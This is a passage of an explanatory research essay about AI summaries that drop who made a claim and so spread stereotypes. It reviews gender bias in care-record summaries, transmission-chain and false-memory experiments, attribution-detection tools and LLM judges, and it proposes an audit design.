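The gap in physical health terms is under 5%, which few people would notice, but the individual words differ more and form a pattern. Gemma wrote of an 84-year-old man with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the record described a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman. The stereotype of women who cope and men who need help appears only when the summaries are compared, and a social worker would normally see just one.

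Both programs that rated tone scored Gemma's summaries as more positive about women, but their scores barely correlated (0.09), so this result is weak evidence on its own. It does fit the word counts, since a summary that mentions fewer illnesses is likely to sound more positive.

The older models showed differences too. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", a statement missing from the man's version. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. But Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a care worker treats the woman it describes.

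Given the same facts about a man and a woman, Gemma included fewer of the serious ones for the woman. Almost all the difference came from these omissions rather than from illnesses invented for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model named a condition missing from the record, 11 of them for women.

English authorities allocate care by need, so a woman whose summary understates her illnesses might wait longer or get less help. Rickman did not test this, since no social workers made decisions from the summaries. The study covered one authority and used texts of no more than 500 words, while full care records can span decades. Language models vary their wording from run to run, but about 400 invented case notes gave similar results for Gemma and Llama 3.

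Google responded that Gemma had since reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. The newer release alone doesn't show that the problem has gone. Gemma3-1B, from that generation, did better than Apple's model in the AI Forensics tests, but those tests did not involve care records. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), Rickman calls for rigorous bias testing of all AI systems because more are coming into use all the time.

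### Which stereotypes attribution could prevent

Keeping attribution would have helped only with the search answers. Google could have written that conspiracy theorists falsely call Obama a Muslim, or that Lynn's estimates of national IQ are disputed. Readers need to know how little support each claim has, as well as who made it. A vague phrase such as "some accounts" might have left them as confused as the note about the Klan did. But the information was available, and a summary that kept both the believer's identity and the source's assessment of the belief would have prevented the false impression.

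An added stereotype would be worse if the summary attributed it to someone. If a colleague's message leaves it unclear which client tested positive, the summary "Your colleague says the gay client tested positive" attributes to the colleague a connection that the model invented. The recipient would have more reason to believe it and might think less of the colleague. The remedy is to check each claim against the message and remove or reword any that the message doesn't support. This is an ordinary faithfulness test, though a checker that shared the model's assumptions about nurses and surgeons might make the same mistake.

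A faithfulness test would miss most of what Gemma did to the women's records, because a sentence like "Mrs Smith had health complications" is true whether or not it is attributed to the social worker. Gemma used a kind of attribution more often for women. It tended to begin their summaries with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", whereas a man's summary would begin "Mr Smith has care needs", so the word "text" appeared nearly twice as often for women. These openings tell the reader where the information comes from but take up space that could have held a diagnosis.

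To find a stereotype that comes from what a summary includes or omits, a tester has to change the person's group in the text, summarise it again and compare the two summaries. Correcting it requires a rule about what to include, such as listing every current diagnosis for everyone. A summary of Reed's column would need a similar rule, because it could name her in every sentence and still report her one complaint about a worker from Northtown while omitting her praise for the other four.

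## Whether stereotypes survive retelling and change readers' judgements

People often repeat a summary from memory, and other programs often summarise it again. Leaving out the name of the person who made a claim about a group therefore does more harm if the claim keeps being repeated without it. The harm also depends on whether readers ignore what the summary implies about the group or judge its members differently afterwards.

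### Passing a story along a chain

Psychologists study retelling with a *transmission chain*, an experiment in which each participant or model retells the previous one's version of a text. Frederic Bartlett popularised the method, as Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. He had English participants pass on "The War of the Ghosts", a story from a culture they didn't know. One of them turned its ghosts into a tribe called "ghosts". The story kept changing until it matched what the tellers expected of a story, and then changed little.

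Newer experiments often start chains from two versions of a text that differ in one detail. For *From Storytelling to Facebook*, researchers put 1,080 people in the UK into 360 chains of three, the standard length. One story, a few sentences long, described a disease outbreak in a hospital. In half of its chains, the likely source was contact with contaminated faeces, and the other half had a neutral detail instead. If the disgusting detail survives more often than the neutral one, the detail itself must be the cause, because the rest of the story is the same.

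*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, an article on these methods, reports that people in retelling chains favour negative information over positive, social information over non-social, and details that fit a stereotype over details that contradict it. Anna Reed's claim that young people from Northtown don't want to work is negative and social, and it also fits a stereotype if her readers already think badly of the town. It should therefore survive retelling better than her name, which has none of these features.

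### How balanced material became stereotyped

In *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* (Dallimore, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a stereotype appeared in material that had not contained it. Students studied photographs of eight women and eight men. Each face came with six traits: two that people associate with women, such as "caring", two that they associate with men, such as "arrogant", and two neutral ones, such as "secretive". The women as a group had exactly the same traits as the men.

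The students then saw the faces again and tried to remember which traits belonged to whom. Each student's answers, including the mistakes, became the material for the next student. The first experiment had 64 students in 16 chains of four. The students didn't know they were in a chain and had nobody to impress, so the researchers could rule out the wish to please an audience as the reason people repeat stereotypes.

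After four students, feminine traits had begun to be attributed more to the women and masculine traits more to the men. The evidence was modest in this first experiment, stronger in two further ones that presented the people in a stereotypically feminine or masculine occupation, and weaker in a fourth where all the faces in a set were of one gender. Memory alone can therefore reintroduce a stereotype, though the first experiment's 64 participants were all students and mostly women.

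Small biases matter in a chain because they multiply. Suppose each person remembers 90% of the details that fit a stereotype and 80% of those that contradict it. After *n* retellings, the shares that survive are

0.9ⁿ and 0.8ⁿ.

After one retelling, 90% and 80% remain, a difference few people would notice. After four, 66% and 41% remain. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that every reteller has the same bias and that nobody checks the original.

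### ChatGPT as the reteller

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT repeatedly summarise stories from earlier human experiments and tracked which details survived, including those that fitted or broke gender stereotypes. According to Breithaupt and colleagues, the model showed the same preferences as people, keeping more of what was stereotypical, negative, social or threatening. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* concludes that people probably have these preferences outside the laboratory too, because ChatGPT learned from text that people had put on the internet.

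Breithaupt and colleagues compared people and ChatGPT more directly, though not on stereotypes. They gave ChatGPT 116 short stories that 348 people had already retold in chains of three, with the same instructions. People shortened the stories gradually, and at each step 55% to 60% of their words and concepts were new. ChatGPT made most of its cuts in the first retelling and then changed little. The comparison is not quite fair to the people because they had to write from memory after the story had disappeared from the screen.

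One of the stories shows how a retelling can drop the speaker and state a claim as fact. A lonely old man's wife is often away looking after a grandchild. The narrator, a neighbour, writes that she "insists that she's needed elsewhere", which leaves open whether she really is. ChatGPT's first retelling says the man is alone "because his wife is caring for their grandchild", which removes both her insistence and the narrator's doubt. The neighbours, who don't want to hear about the man's politics, also tell him that they have work to do. All three of ChatGPT's versions present this excuse as fact by saying that they "decline due to work".

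The human versions were worse in other ways. By the third, the wife was avoiding her husband because they fought over politics, which nobody in the original had suggested. ChatGPT's version would inform a reader better, but its errors are harder to spot because every statement in it has some basis in the story.

If other models behave like this one, a stereotype has less chance to grow in a chain of AI summaries than in a chain of people, because most of the change happens in the first summary. For the same reason, a name lost in that summary stays lost. A chain that alternates between models and people, as when somebody repeats an AI answer to a friend who posts it online, could both lose names and strengthen stereotypes.

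Both studies used versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI replaced long ago. *StereoTales* (2026) tested newer models, but had them invent stories instead of retelling them. It extracted the main character's social traits from about 650,000 stories by 23 models in 10 languages, and found more than 1,500 associations between traits that the models produced too often. The stereotypes changed with the language of the prompt. Models of this generation do very well on tests that ask them to recognise bias, with Claude Opus scoring 99.7% on one called BBQ, but they can evidently still write stereotyped fiction. The study doesn't show whether they also keep stereotypical details when they summarise somebody else's text, where the source limits what they can add.

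### AI advice about strangers

The best evidence on the fourth link, where a reader's belief about a group grows stronger, comes from four experiments with 782 people, reported in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025). Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the traits that best fitted their first impression. The 48 traits came from the same laboratory as the balanced teams above. Earlier raters had scored each trait on a five-point scale, from strongly associated with women to strongly associated with men.

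The experiments went as follows:

1. Participants judged 12 men and 12 women without help. This gave their ordinary level of stereotyping.
2. They judged 24 new faces, again half men and half women, with recommendations that they believed came from an AI that had analysed the photographs.
3. In one group, the advice always fitted the stereotype. In another, it always contradicted it, so that every woman got masculine traits and every man feminine ones. Some experiments also had groups with neutral or mixed advice.

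Participants did not have to follow the advice. In the first two experiments, it consisted of two highlighted traits. In the others, it was a description of about 30 words that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote from three traits the researchers gave it. The descriptions never mentioned gender, so the stereotype, as with the care summaries, lay only in the difference between the descriptions of women and those of men.

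A participant's bias is the average score of the traits chosen for men minus the average for women:

*B* = mean score for men − mean score for women.

A positive *B* means the choices fit the stereotype. In every group, *B* was positive before the advice. Stereotypical advice raised it, and advice that contradicted the stereotype made it negative, meaning participants described the women in more masculine terms than the men. To measure how strongly the advice influenced participants, Allan and colleagues divided *B* in the second round by the same difference calculated for the advice.

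| Experiment | Form of advice | Participants | Stereotypical advice | Contrary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two highlighted traits | 203 | 37% | 21% |
| 2 | Two highlighted traits | 191 | 46% | 29% |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 text, told to use the exact trait words | 192 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | GPT-3.5 text, free wording | 196 | 51% | 40% |

These are large effects. In the second experiment, the two groups ended 2.59 standard deviations apart, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large difference. But the advice pushed the groups in opposite directions, so this figure overstates how much stereotypical advice alone increased bias.

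Allan and colleagues conclude that advice confirming a stereotype influences people more than advice challenging it. The measure partly builds this in, because it counts the stereotyping that participants would have shown anyway. Suppose that *B* starts at 0.2, that the difference in the advice is 2, and that both kinds of advice move people by 0.8. Stereotypical advice then gives

(0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 50%,

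while contrary advice gives

(0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 30%,

although the two had exactly the same pull. With GPT-3.5's descriptions the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The finding that men's stereotypes resist change more than women's has a similar weakness, since people who agree with advice to call a man masculine may have intended to do so already.

Neutral descriptions eliminated participants' bias in the third experiment, but some bias remained in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 could choose its own words. Participants were less likely to choose the neutral traits when the text didn't name them plainly.

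The fourth experiment also suggests that a stereotype can survive rewording. When GPT-3.5 was free to paraphrase, it used on average about one of the three masculine trait words in each description, compared with 2.4 when it was told to use them. Yet the descriptions influenced people about as much as before. A summary that replaced Reed's "don't want to work" with "show limited interest in employment" might sound fairer without changing what readers thought of the next applicant from Northtown.

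The advice stayed on the screen while participants made their choices, and Allan and colleagues did not test them again without it. The experiments show that AI text can change people's judgements while they can see it, not that it leaves them with stronger beliefs about men and women. Participants also had almost no other information, and an employer with an applicant's references would probably rely on the AI less. No group got the same advice from a person, so the effect may have little to do with AI.

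### Misremembering a road sign

A summary can have a lasting effect only if readers remember its content. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a false summary can change people's memory of something they saw themselves. Participants watched an animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and answered questions about the video. For some, the summary named the wrong sign.

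SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports a sample of 328 people after attention checks. Those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. Each question offered two answers, so the difference of 38.8 percentage points means that for about 39 people in every 100, the answer depended on which summary they had read. If about half the sample read the misleading summary, 44.8% is too close to 50% to support SmarterArticles' claim that it is worse than a coin toss.

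People hadn't forgotten the whole video, since 96.6% correctly remembered whether the scene took place during the day or at night. But the result doesn't prove that the summary replaced a memory, because somebody who never noticed the sign would reasonably rely on the summary and give the same answers as somebody whose memory had changed.

The researchers planted the error by editing AI-written summaries so that the sign was wrong. The experiment therefore shows the effect of such a mistake, not how often it occurs. In a separate test, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote 20 summaries of the two clips, and 19 left out the collision.

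According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), whether participants believed an AI or a person had written their summary made no difference to their memory, and neither did how much they trusted AI. This doesn't show that attribution fails, because the label identified who had written the summary, while attribution identifies whose claim the summary reports. Telling readers that the driver's lawyer says there was a yield sign gives them a reason to doubt it, while telling them that an AI wrote the summary gives them no particular reason to.

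The study's material contained no stereotypes, but it bears on the third link, where a reader takes a claim as fact. In one respect it was a hard test, because the participants had seen the event and could compare the claim with their own memory. Most readers of a summary of Reed's column have never read the column. However, the participants had no stake in a road sign, and readers may defend their view of Northtown much harder, particularly if they live there.

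A conversation with an AI may cause more false memories than a summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which 180 people received honest or misleading information from an AI, either as a summary or in a chat. The MIT Media Lab, whose researchers worked on the experiment, reports that misleading chats produced significantly more false memories than misleading summaries. If so, someone who asks an assistant several questions about Northtown may be more likely to form false memories than someone who reads one notification.

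### Forgetting who said it

Attribution can protect readers only while they remember it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students the same articles under the names of trusted or distrusted sources. Immediately afterwards, the articles with trusted names had changed more opinions. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared, partly because students had come to accept claims they had at first discounted. Psychologists call this delayed persuasion the *sleeper effect*.

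If this happened with Reed's column, a reader who learned that she had only driven through Northtown would dismiss her claim at first. A month later, the reader would remember reading something about lazy young people there, but not that Reed hardly knew the town. By then, the reader might be no better off than someone who had read the claim stated as fact.

The sleeper effect is not inevitable, though. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Kumkale and Albarracín combined the results of many experiments and found that the effect was stronger when people learned about the doubtful source after reading the message. This is a reason to start the sentence with "Reed, who has never lived there, says that…" rather than put her name in a footnote or a link that the reader may open later.

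*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people can remember an idea but forget where it came from. Participants came up with ideas and then developed them, with or without an AI's help at each stage. When tested later, they recognised about 88% to 98% of the ideas. But when the AI had helped with the idea and the person had developed it alone, they correctly remembered its source only 37.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% when no AI was used at either stage. Participants were remembering their own work, so these percentages don't carry over to reading the news. But they suggest that people confuse sources most when they add their own thinking, as a reader does when connecting Reed's claim with a rude waiter from Northtown. Children in the Zarpie videos may have had a similar difficulty, since hints that the speaker was ignorant helped them less when the questions came at the end.

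Repetition can also make a claim more believable. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Students grew more confident in the statements that were repeated in every session, whether they were true or false, while their ratings of new statements stayed the same. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

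Lost attribution could make repetition more persuasive, because readers can't tell how many people made the claim. Suppose five AI products summarise Reed's column and a reader sees all five summaries. If they all name her, the reader can tell that they repeat one woman's opinion. If none does, they seem to be five separate reports that young people from Northtown don't want to work. The reader may then reasonably believe the claim, because independent reports that agree are usually better evidence than one, even though these all come from the same column.

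Attribution probably helps less after a delay than on the day, but it still helps in two ways. If knowing who made a claim leads a reader to reject it at once, that reader is less likely to repeat it, which stops a chain of retelling early. A name also gives the reader something to look up later, and a reader who forgets it can find it again more easily if it was in the text. Neither point comes from an experiment on summaries, and none of the experiments on readers above compared the same claim about a group with and without its speaker.

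### Reasons to expect a small effect

There is little evidence so far that people discount text because an AI wrote it. The label made no difference to memory of the road sign, and MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* likewise reports false memories in people who knew that the material came from an AI. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on shopping, people who had already rated a product moved their ratings towards an AI summary after seeing it. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that AI summaries of reviews made people keener to buy than human-written text did. But shoppers want advice, and a reader who gets an unrequested opinion about Northtown might be more suspicious.

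Readers' prior views are a better reason for caution. Someone who already believes that young people in Northtown are lazy can hardly believe it more strongly, and someone who has taught there for years will not change their mind because of one sentence. The people most open to influence are those who know nothing about the group. The experiments test this situation, using invented peoples such as the Zarpies or photographs of strangers, so they probably overstate the effect on views of familiar groups. They also expose participants to the message more intensively than the news does. Allan and colleagues gave participants 24 pieces of advice in a row that all pointed the same way, while a news reader might meet one such sentence in a week.

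Many things besides stereotypes affect what people remember. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* measured how the type of content and the prestige of the teller influenced what people recalled from stories. The two together explained only about 11% of the variation in recall. Much more came from differences the researchers had not controlled, such as how attentive participants were. An influence of this size can still add up over many retellings if it always pushes in the same direction, but it would be hard to see in any one reader.

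Readers of AI summaries may not remember or pass on much. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health from chatbots or web searches. The chatbot users offered fewer concrete facts afterwards, and raters found their advice less trustworthy and less worth following. That should slow the spread of stereotypes from person to person. But a reader who first forgets details, such as a name or a number, could be left with the worst part of Reed's column, the general impression that "they don't want to work."

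Finally, people would meet many of the same claims without AI. Headline writers also leave out names to save space, and friends repeat opinions without saying whose they are. The harm that AI adds is the difference between what readers believe after reading the summary and what they would have believed after reading the human version. There may be no difference if they would otherwise have read a headline that made the same bare claim. But if they would have read Reed's column, the summary has removed their best reasons to doubt the claim, which are Reed's name at the top and the words "in my experience".

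AI summaries could also weaken stereotypes. Contrary descriptions reversed people's stereotypes in Allan and colleagues' experiments, so a summary that repeated a columnist's praise for Northtown's young people without attributing it might reduce prejudice against them. The reader would still be taking one person's opinion as fact. The overall effect on stereotypes would depend on which opinions about the group are most common in the texts people ask AI to summarise.

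## How to measure attribution loss and its effect on stereotypes

Most automatic scores for summaries measure faithfulness, so a summary scores well if all its claims appear in the source. Reed's claim about young people from Northtown appears in her column, so a summary that repeats it as fact, without attribution, can still score well. An audit of attribution loss therefore needs a different measure.

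### Why a bare fact passes a support check

The test by Rashkin and colleagues, called "attributable to identified sources", has this weakness because raters put "According to" and the source in front of a summary before judging it. Five people rate each summary in two stages. They first read it without the article and say whether they understand all of it. A summary about "the bill" fails at this stage if it never explains which bill. Raters who understand the summary then see the article and judge whether it fully supports the summary.

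Grade D is easy to understand, so it passes the first stage. In the second stage, the raters add "According to the column" themselves, so they have no reason to notice that the summary left it out.

Under the instructions, raters also consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a rule taken from NPR's ethics handbook. Reed might well accept D, which states her view more firmly than she did. The rule doesn't cover the young people of Northtown, who have more reason to object.

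The raters in *Where did you get that?* used a looser standard. They could mark a source sentence as support even if it backed only part of the summary sentence, so a rater who noticed the missing hedge could still pass D.

Automatic scores can also miss when a summary attributes a view to the wrong speaker. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) use an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. They scored four summaries with BERTScore, a common measure that compares the meanings of words in two texts. They then had a language model read only the summary and write down what each speaker seemed to have said, and used BERTScore to compare each reconstruction with that speaker's actual words.

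| Summary of the debate | Whole text compared | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Correct, but in new words | 0.62 | 0.56 |

With the usual method, the swapped opinions scored higher than the correct paraphrase. The new method scores the paraphrase higher, but the two scores, 0.56 and 0.50, are so close that a low score could mean either a wrong speaker or different wording.

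The reconstruction step seems more dependable than the score. Three experts checked what the model had extracted for 30 speakers in summaries of European Parliament debates, and 96% of their ratings were favourable. An audit of columns could use this step without the score. A model asked to find Reed's views would find one in summaries graded A or B and none in those graded D. It would also find none in a summary that omitted the claim, so the audit would also need to search for the claim itself, regardless of speaker.

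### Why a word list is never complete

A simpler approach is to look for words that signal attribution. The *FACTWASH* program compares a text with its source and flags a claim if words such as "said" have disappeared. Kwon tested the program's word lists on sentences in which other researchers had marked the relevant expressions. *Precision* is the share of the program's detections that were correct, and *recall* is the share of marked sentences that it found.

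| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation ("not") | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Conditions ("if") | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 |

The program is nearly always right when it detects an attribution, but it misses half of all attributions. People can signal that a claim is second-hand or uncertain in too many ways to list, including "overheard", "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is". Negation is easier to cover, since English has only a small set of explicit words for "not" and a list of them can be almost complete. When Kwon searched annotated texts for negations missing from the list, only three were worth adding.

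Kwon tried to close the gap by writing test phrases that the list didn't cover and then adding forty terms to catch them. Recall on those phrases rose from 25% to 92%. Recall was 14% on a second set of similar phrases written afterwards. Three more rounds of additions raised this to 29%, only two more of the 14 phrases. One was "sources say", which the program had missed because its list contained "said" and "says" but not "say".

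A language model can recognise phrases that nobody has listed. Kwon showed a small model one sentence at a time and asked whether it hedged or attributed its claim. The model had to copy out the words that justified its answer, and a program rejected the answer if those words weren't in the sentence. On a sample of 200 sentences for each feature, recall rose from 0.45 to 0.60 for attribution and from 0.62 to 0.79 for hedges, with almost the same precision, but the model still missed four attributions in ten. Under its instructions, a claim also counted as attributed if it came from any person, group, channel or document, so "some say" in grade C would probably count as much as Reed's name in grade A.

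Asking a model to compare the two texts directly gave mixed results. Kwon asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 44 memory notes would mislead a later reader. It missed 14 of the 20 that Kwon considered misleading. One of its explanations was that a note captured the "core fact", which is the same mistake a support check makes. The larger Sonnet 5 missed half of the 20. *FACTWASH* missed only one, though Kwon appears to have tuned it on notes from the same set. On phrases written to defeat word lists, Haiku found 92% of the bad notes and *FACTWASH* found 58%.

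Attribution loss is also hard to detect in opinion columns. Reed is named in the byline, but her sentence about Northtown contains no "said", so a program that compared it with D would find at most a missing hedge. To detect the lost attribution, the program would also need to read the byline and attribute judgements in the column to Reed unless she credits someone else.

### Checklists for LLM judges

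Some developers give an LLM judge a *rubric*, a checklist of questions about each text. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write 30 questions about the faithfulness of summaries. One covers dropped hedges such as "may", and another covers speculation presented as fact. A third covers whether a summary keeps the source's attribution of claims to specific people or studies "without shifting responsibility or generalizing to broader consensus". Grade C, with its "some say", should do badly on that question.

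However, the system averages the scores in each group of six questions, and a small neural network turns the five averages into a single verdict of faithful or unfaithful. The question about attribution counts for a sixth of one average. If the judge answers literally, a high score is good on this question but bad on the one about dropped hedges, so the two could partly cancel out. The verdicts agreed with human labels about 75% of the time across eight languages, giving faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight. This figure doesn't measure how well the judge recognises lost attribution. An audit could use the attribution question alone, but someone would first have to check the judge's answers to it against people's.

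Small differences in a rubric's wording can decide whether D passes. One rubric in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) requires a summary to attribute every statement and opinion to the participant who made it, so D would fail. Another requires only that opinions go to the same person "that the source attributes them to". Reed's column doesn't attribute its own sentences to Reed, so a judge who read this literally could pass D. But the first rubric is too strict for a column, because it would require Reed's name beside the closure of the Northtown shipyard, which is false balance.

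Adding checks can also make a judge much too strict. Asgari and colleagues gave a judge ten general checks for faithfulness, all of which an answer had to pass. Only 41% of the answers that human annotators considered faithful got through, compared with 81% when the judge simply gave a verdict. In return, the judge caught only 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful ones. Each check may look harmless by itself. If ten independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of good summaries, the share that passes them all is

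0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

The researchers also asked a model to review one of its own rubrics. The model extended the checks to cover "opinions stated as fact", which an audit of attribution needs, but it also tightened several other requirements. The share of good summaries that passed fell from 78% to 55%.

It therefore seems better to ask one question about attribution and report the answer separately. The judge's test set also needs plenty of good summaries. In another of the researchers' tests, a rubric caught nearly all the flawed reports but passed fewer than 6% of the correct ones. It would still have been 89% accurate on a set in which nine reports in ten were flawed.

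### Promoting a stereotype or mentioning one

An audit also has to find claims about groups. For *GeniL*, Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) collected more than 50,000 sentences in nine languages, each containing the name of a group and a trait. Three annotators decided whether each sentence generalised about a group and, if so, whether it promoted the generalisation or only mentioned it. "People think the French are very rude" mentions a generalisation, "as French they must be rude" promotes one, and "My French friends think I am rude" does neither. On average across languages, only 5.9% of sentences generalised, so a search for group names near unflattering words would mostly find sentences that don't generalise.

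Under this scheme, sentences graded A, B or C mention a generalisation, and those graded D promote it. Reed's original sentence also promotes it, because she is giving her own view. A summariser that copied her sentence without her name would keep the *GeniL* label but lose the attribution. An audit has to label the source and the summary separately, and count a change from promoting to mentioning as good attribution rather than an error.

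Annotators agreed closely in English (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but much less in Arabic (0.44). The best classifiers that Davani and colleagues trained scored about 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with about 6 for random guessing. They are accurate enough to find candidates for people to check, but not to produce the final count. The scheme also misses generalisations spread over two sentences, as when a writer describes meeting a Frenchman and then adds that of course he was rude.

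### A proposed audit

The following design is this reference's own proposal. It would measure the second link in the chain, where a summary drops the holder of an opinion:

1. Collect opinion columns that contain a judgement about a social group and a matched judgement about something else. Reed's sentence could be matched with "In my experience, old houses in Northtown aren't worth restoring." Both are generics with the same hedge, and the two should be about equally prominent in the column.
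2. Ask each summariser for an ordinary summary of a fixed length, without mentioning attribution.
3. Have people classify what happened to each opinion. The summary may have omitted it, attributed it to the right person, attributed it vaguely or wrongly, kept only a hedge, or stated it as a bare fact.
4. Calculate the loss rate separately for the two kinds of opinion.

The *loss rate* is

*L* = opinions stated as bare fact / opinions carried into the summary.

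Omitted opinions don't count in either number, because they can't mislead a reader, but an audit should still report them. Suppose one summariser includes 50 of 100 opinions and states 10 as fact, while another includes all 100 and states 15 as fact. The first has a higher loss rate (20% against 15%) but gives readers fewer opinions stated as fact.

*L* counts only grade D, but grade C also loses its attribution, so the audit should report vague attributions beside *L*. It should also record their exact words, because a phrase can survive without conveying much doubt. In a wider test for *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon found that when "I heard" preceded a claim about somebody's access rights, one model granted no requests and another granted 85%.

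*Amplification* is the difference between the two loss rates:

*A* = *L* for claims about groups − *L* for matched claims about other things.

A positive *A* would mean that summarisers present opinions about people as fact more readily than opinions about houses. If *A* were zero, they would treat both kinds alike but could still present many stereotypes as fact. *A* describes only the summaries, so a high value wouldn't show that anyone's prejudice had grown.

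Real columns won't always contain a good match, so researchers could create a second set of texts by changing a single sentence in the same column, much as Rickman changed only the gender in care records. The real columns would show how often attribution loss happens, and the edited ones would show whether the subject of the claim causes it.

### How many opinions to check

Suppose a summariser states 30 of 200 opinions about groups as bare fact, and 18 of 200 matched opinions about other things. The loss rates are 15% and 9%, so *A* is 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is

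0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.09 × 0.91/200) = 0.06 ± 0.063,

or about −0.3 to 12.3 points. The result is inconclusive. It is compatible with no difference at all, and also with a gap twice as large as the one observed.

To plan a larger audit, suppose the true rates are 6% and 12%. A study with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.06² ≈ 350

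independent opinions of each kind. The same gap between 9% and 15% would take about 460, because rates closer to 50% vary more by chance.

These are numbers of opinions that reach the summary. If summarisers omit a third of them, the researchers have to start with about 530 of each kind. Opinions from the same column aren't independent either, because a summary that opens with "Reed argues that" may protect all of them at once. With five opinions per column and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the number required grows by a factor of

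1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8,

to about 630 of each kind. Summarising the same column ten times adds even less, since the repeats show how one model varies on one text.

A varied sample matters as much as a large one. Kwon found no clear effect of labelled fields when testing ten claims about office work, but found a clear effect with a more varied set of sixty claims. An audit based only on columns about immigration could mislead in the same way.

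### Disagreement among annotators

People will disagree about which sentences are opinions and whether a summary has attributed them. Rashkin and colleagues' raters agreed fairly well on whether articles supported summaries (0.69, where 1 is perfect), but less well on whether they could understand the summaries (0.46). When two of the researchers rated 50 summaries, their agreement with the raters on whether the summaries were understandable was no better than chance (−0.04). The researchers were stricter about vague wording, which matters here because grade C is vague.

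Annotators disagree partly because of their own beliefs. Pew's respondents seemed more likely to call a statement factual if they agreed with it, so an annotator who dislikes Northtown may not notice that D is an opinion. The researchers could replace the subject of each claim with a blank, as in "[…] do not want to work", before anyone classifies it. Annotators would then also find it harder to tell claims about groups from the matched ones, though they could sometimes guess from words like "work".

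At least three people should classify each opinion independently, and the researchers should publish every label, as Davani and colleagues did. The researchers can then calculate *A* twice, once by majority vote and once using only unanimous cases. If the two results differ in direction, the finding depends on how people define an opinion. The broadcasters' rating scale recorded how serious a problem was, but not whether a name was missing or wrong, so an audit should count missing names and wrong names separately.

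If an LLM judge does most of the labelling, people need to check its answers on both claims about groups and other claims. Suppose the true loss rate is 12% for both, but the judge detects 95% of the lost attributions in claims about groups and only 75% in other claims. It would report loss rates of 11.4% and 9%, a gap of 2.4 points that doesn't exist. This is a realistic risk. When Kwon checked a judge's answers by hand, Kwon disagreed with it on 6 of 24 notes written in one format and 1 of 26 in the other. An earlier fault in Kwon's program had inflated a 4-point difference to 9.3 points by discarding some of the judge's clearest answers because they weren't in the expected format.

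### What people would have written

A loss rate of 15% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistake. Journalists could summarise the same columns at the same length, and the annotators could classify their summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The newspaper's own headline is another useful comparison, since many readers would otherwise have seen that instead of the summary.

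Human summaries are a useful comparison, but they shouldn't be the standard of correctness. Rashkin and colleagues also rated the highlights that journalists had written for the news articles in their study. The articles fully supported only 54.1% of the highlights that raters could understand, a lower share than for any of the three summarising programs. If journalists stated 14% of opinions as fact and a model 15%, the model would have added little to an existing problem. If the journalists' rate were 3%, the model's 15% would be much more serious.

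### An experiment with readers

The audit can't show whether readers believe an opinion when a summary states it as fact. The second half of the proposal is therefore an experiment that varies both the attribution and the wording. Participants would read one of four summaries, or the full column as a control. The column would contain both Reed's general claim and her evidence for it, so that every summary has a basis in the source.

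| | Generic | Quantified |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution kept | Columnist Anna Reed writes that young people from Northtown don't want to work. | Columnist Anna Reed writes that three young people she hired from Northtown didn't want to work. |
| Attribution dropped | Young people from Northtown don't want to work. | Three young people hired from Northtown didn't want to work. |

In Hoicka and colleagues' experiment, "most" led people to generalise as readily as a generic did, so the quantified version uses a number instead. All the summaries leave out "in my experience", so a difference between the rows can't come from that hedge.

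Participants would read the summary among several unrelated ones, to make the purpose less obvious, and then answer three questions:
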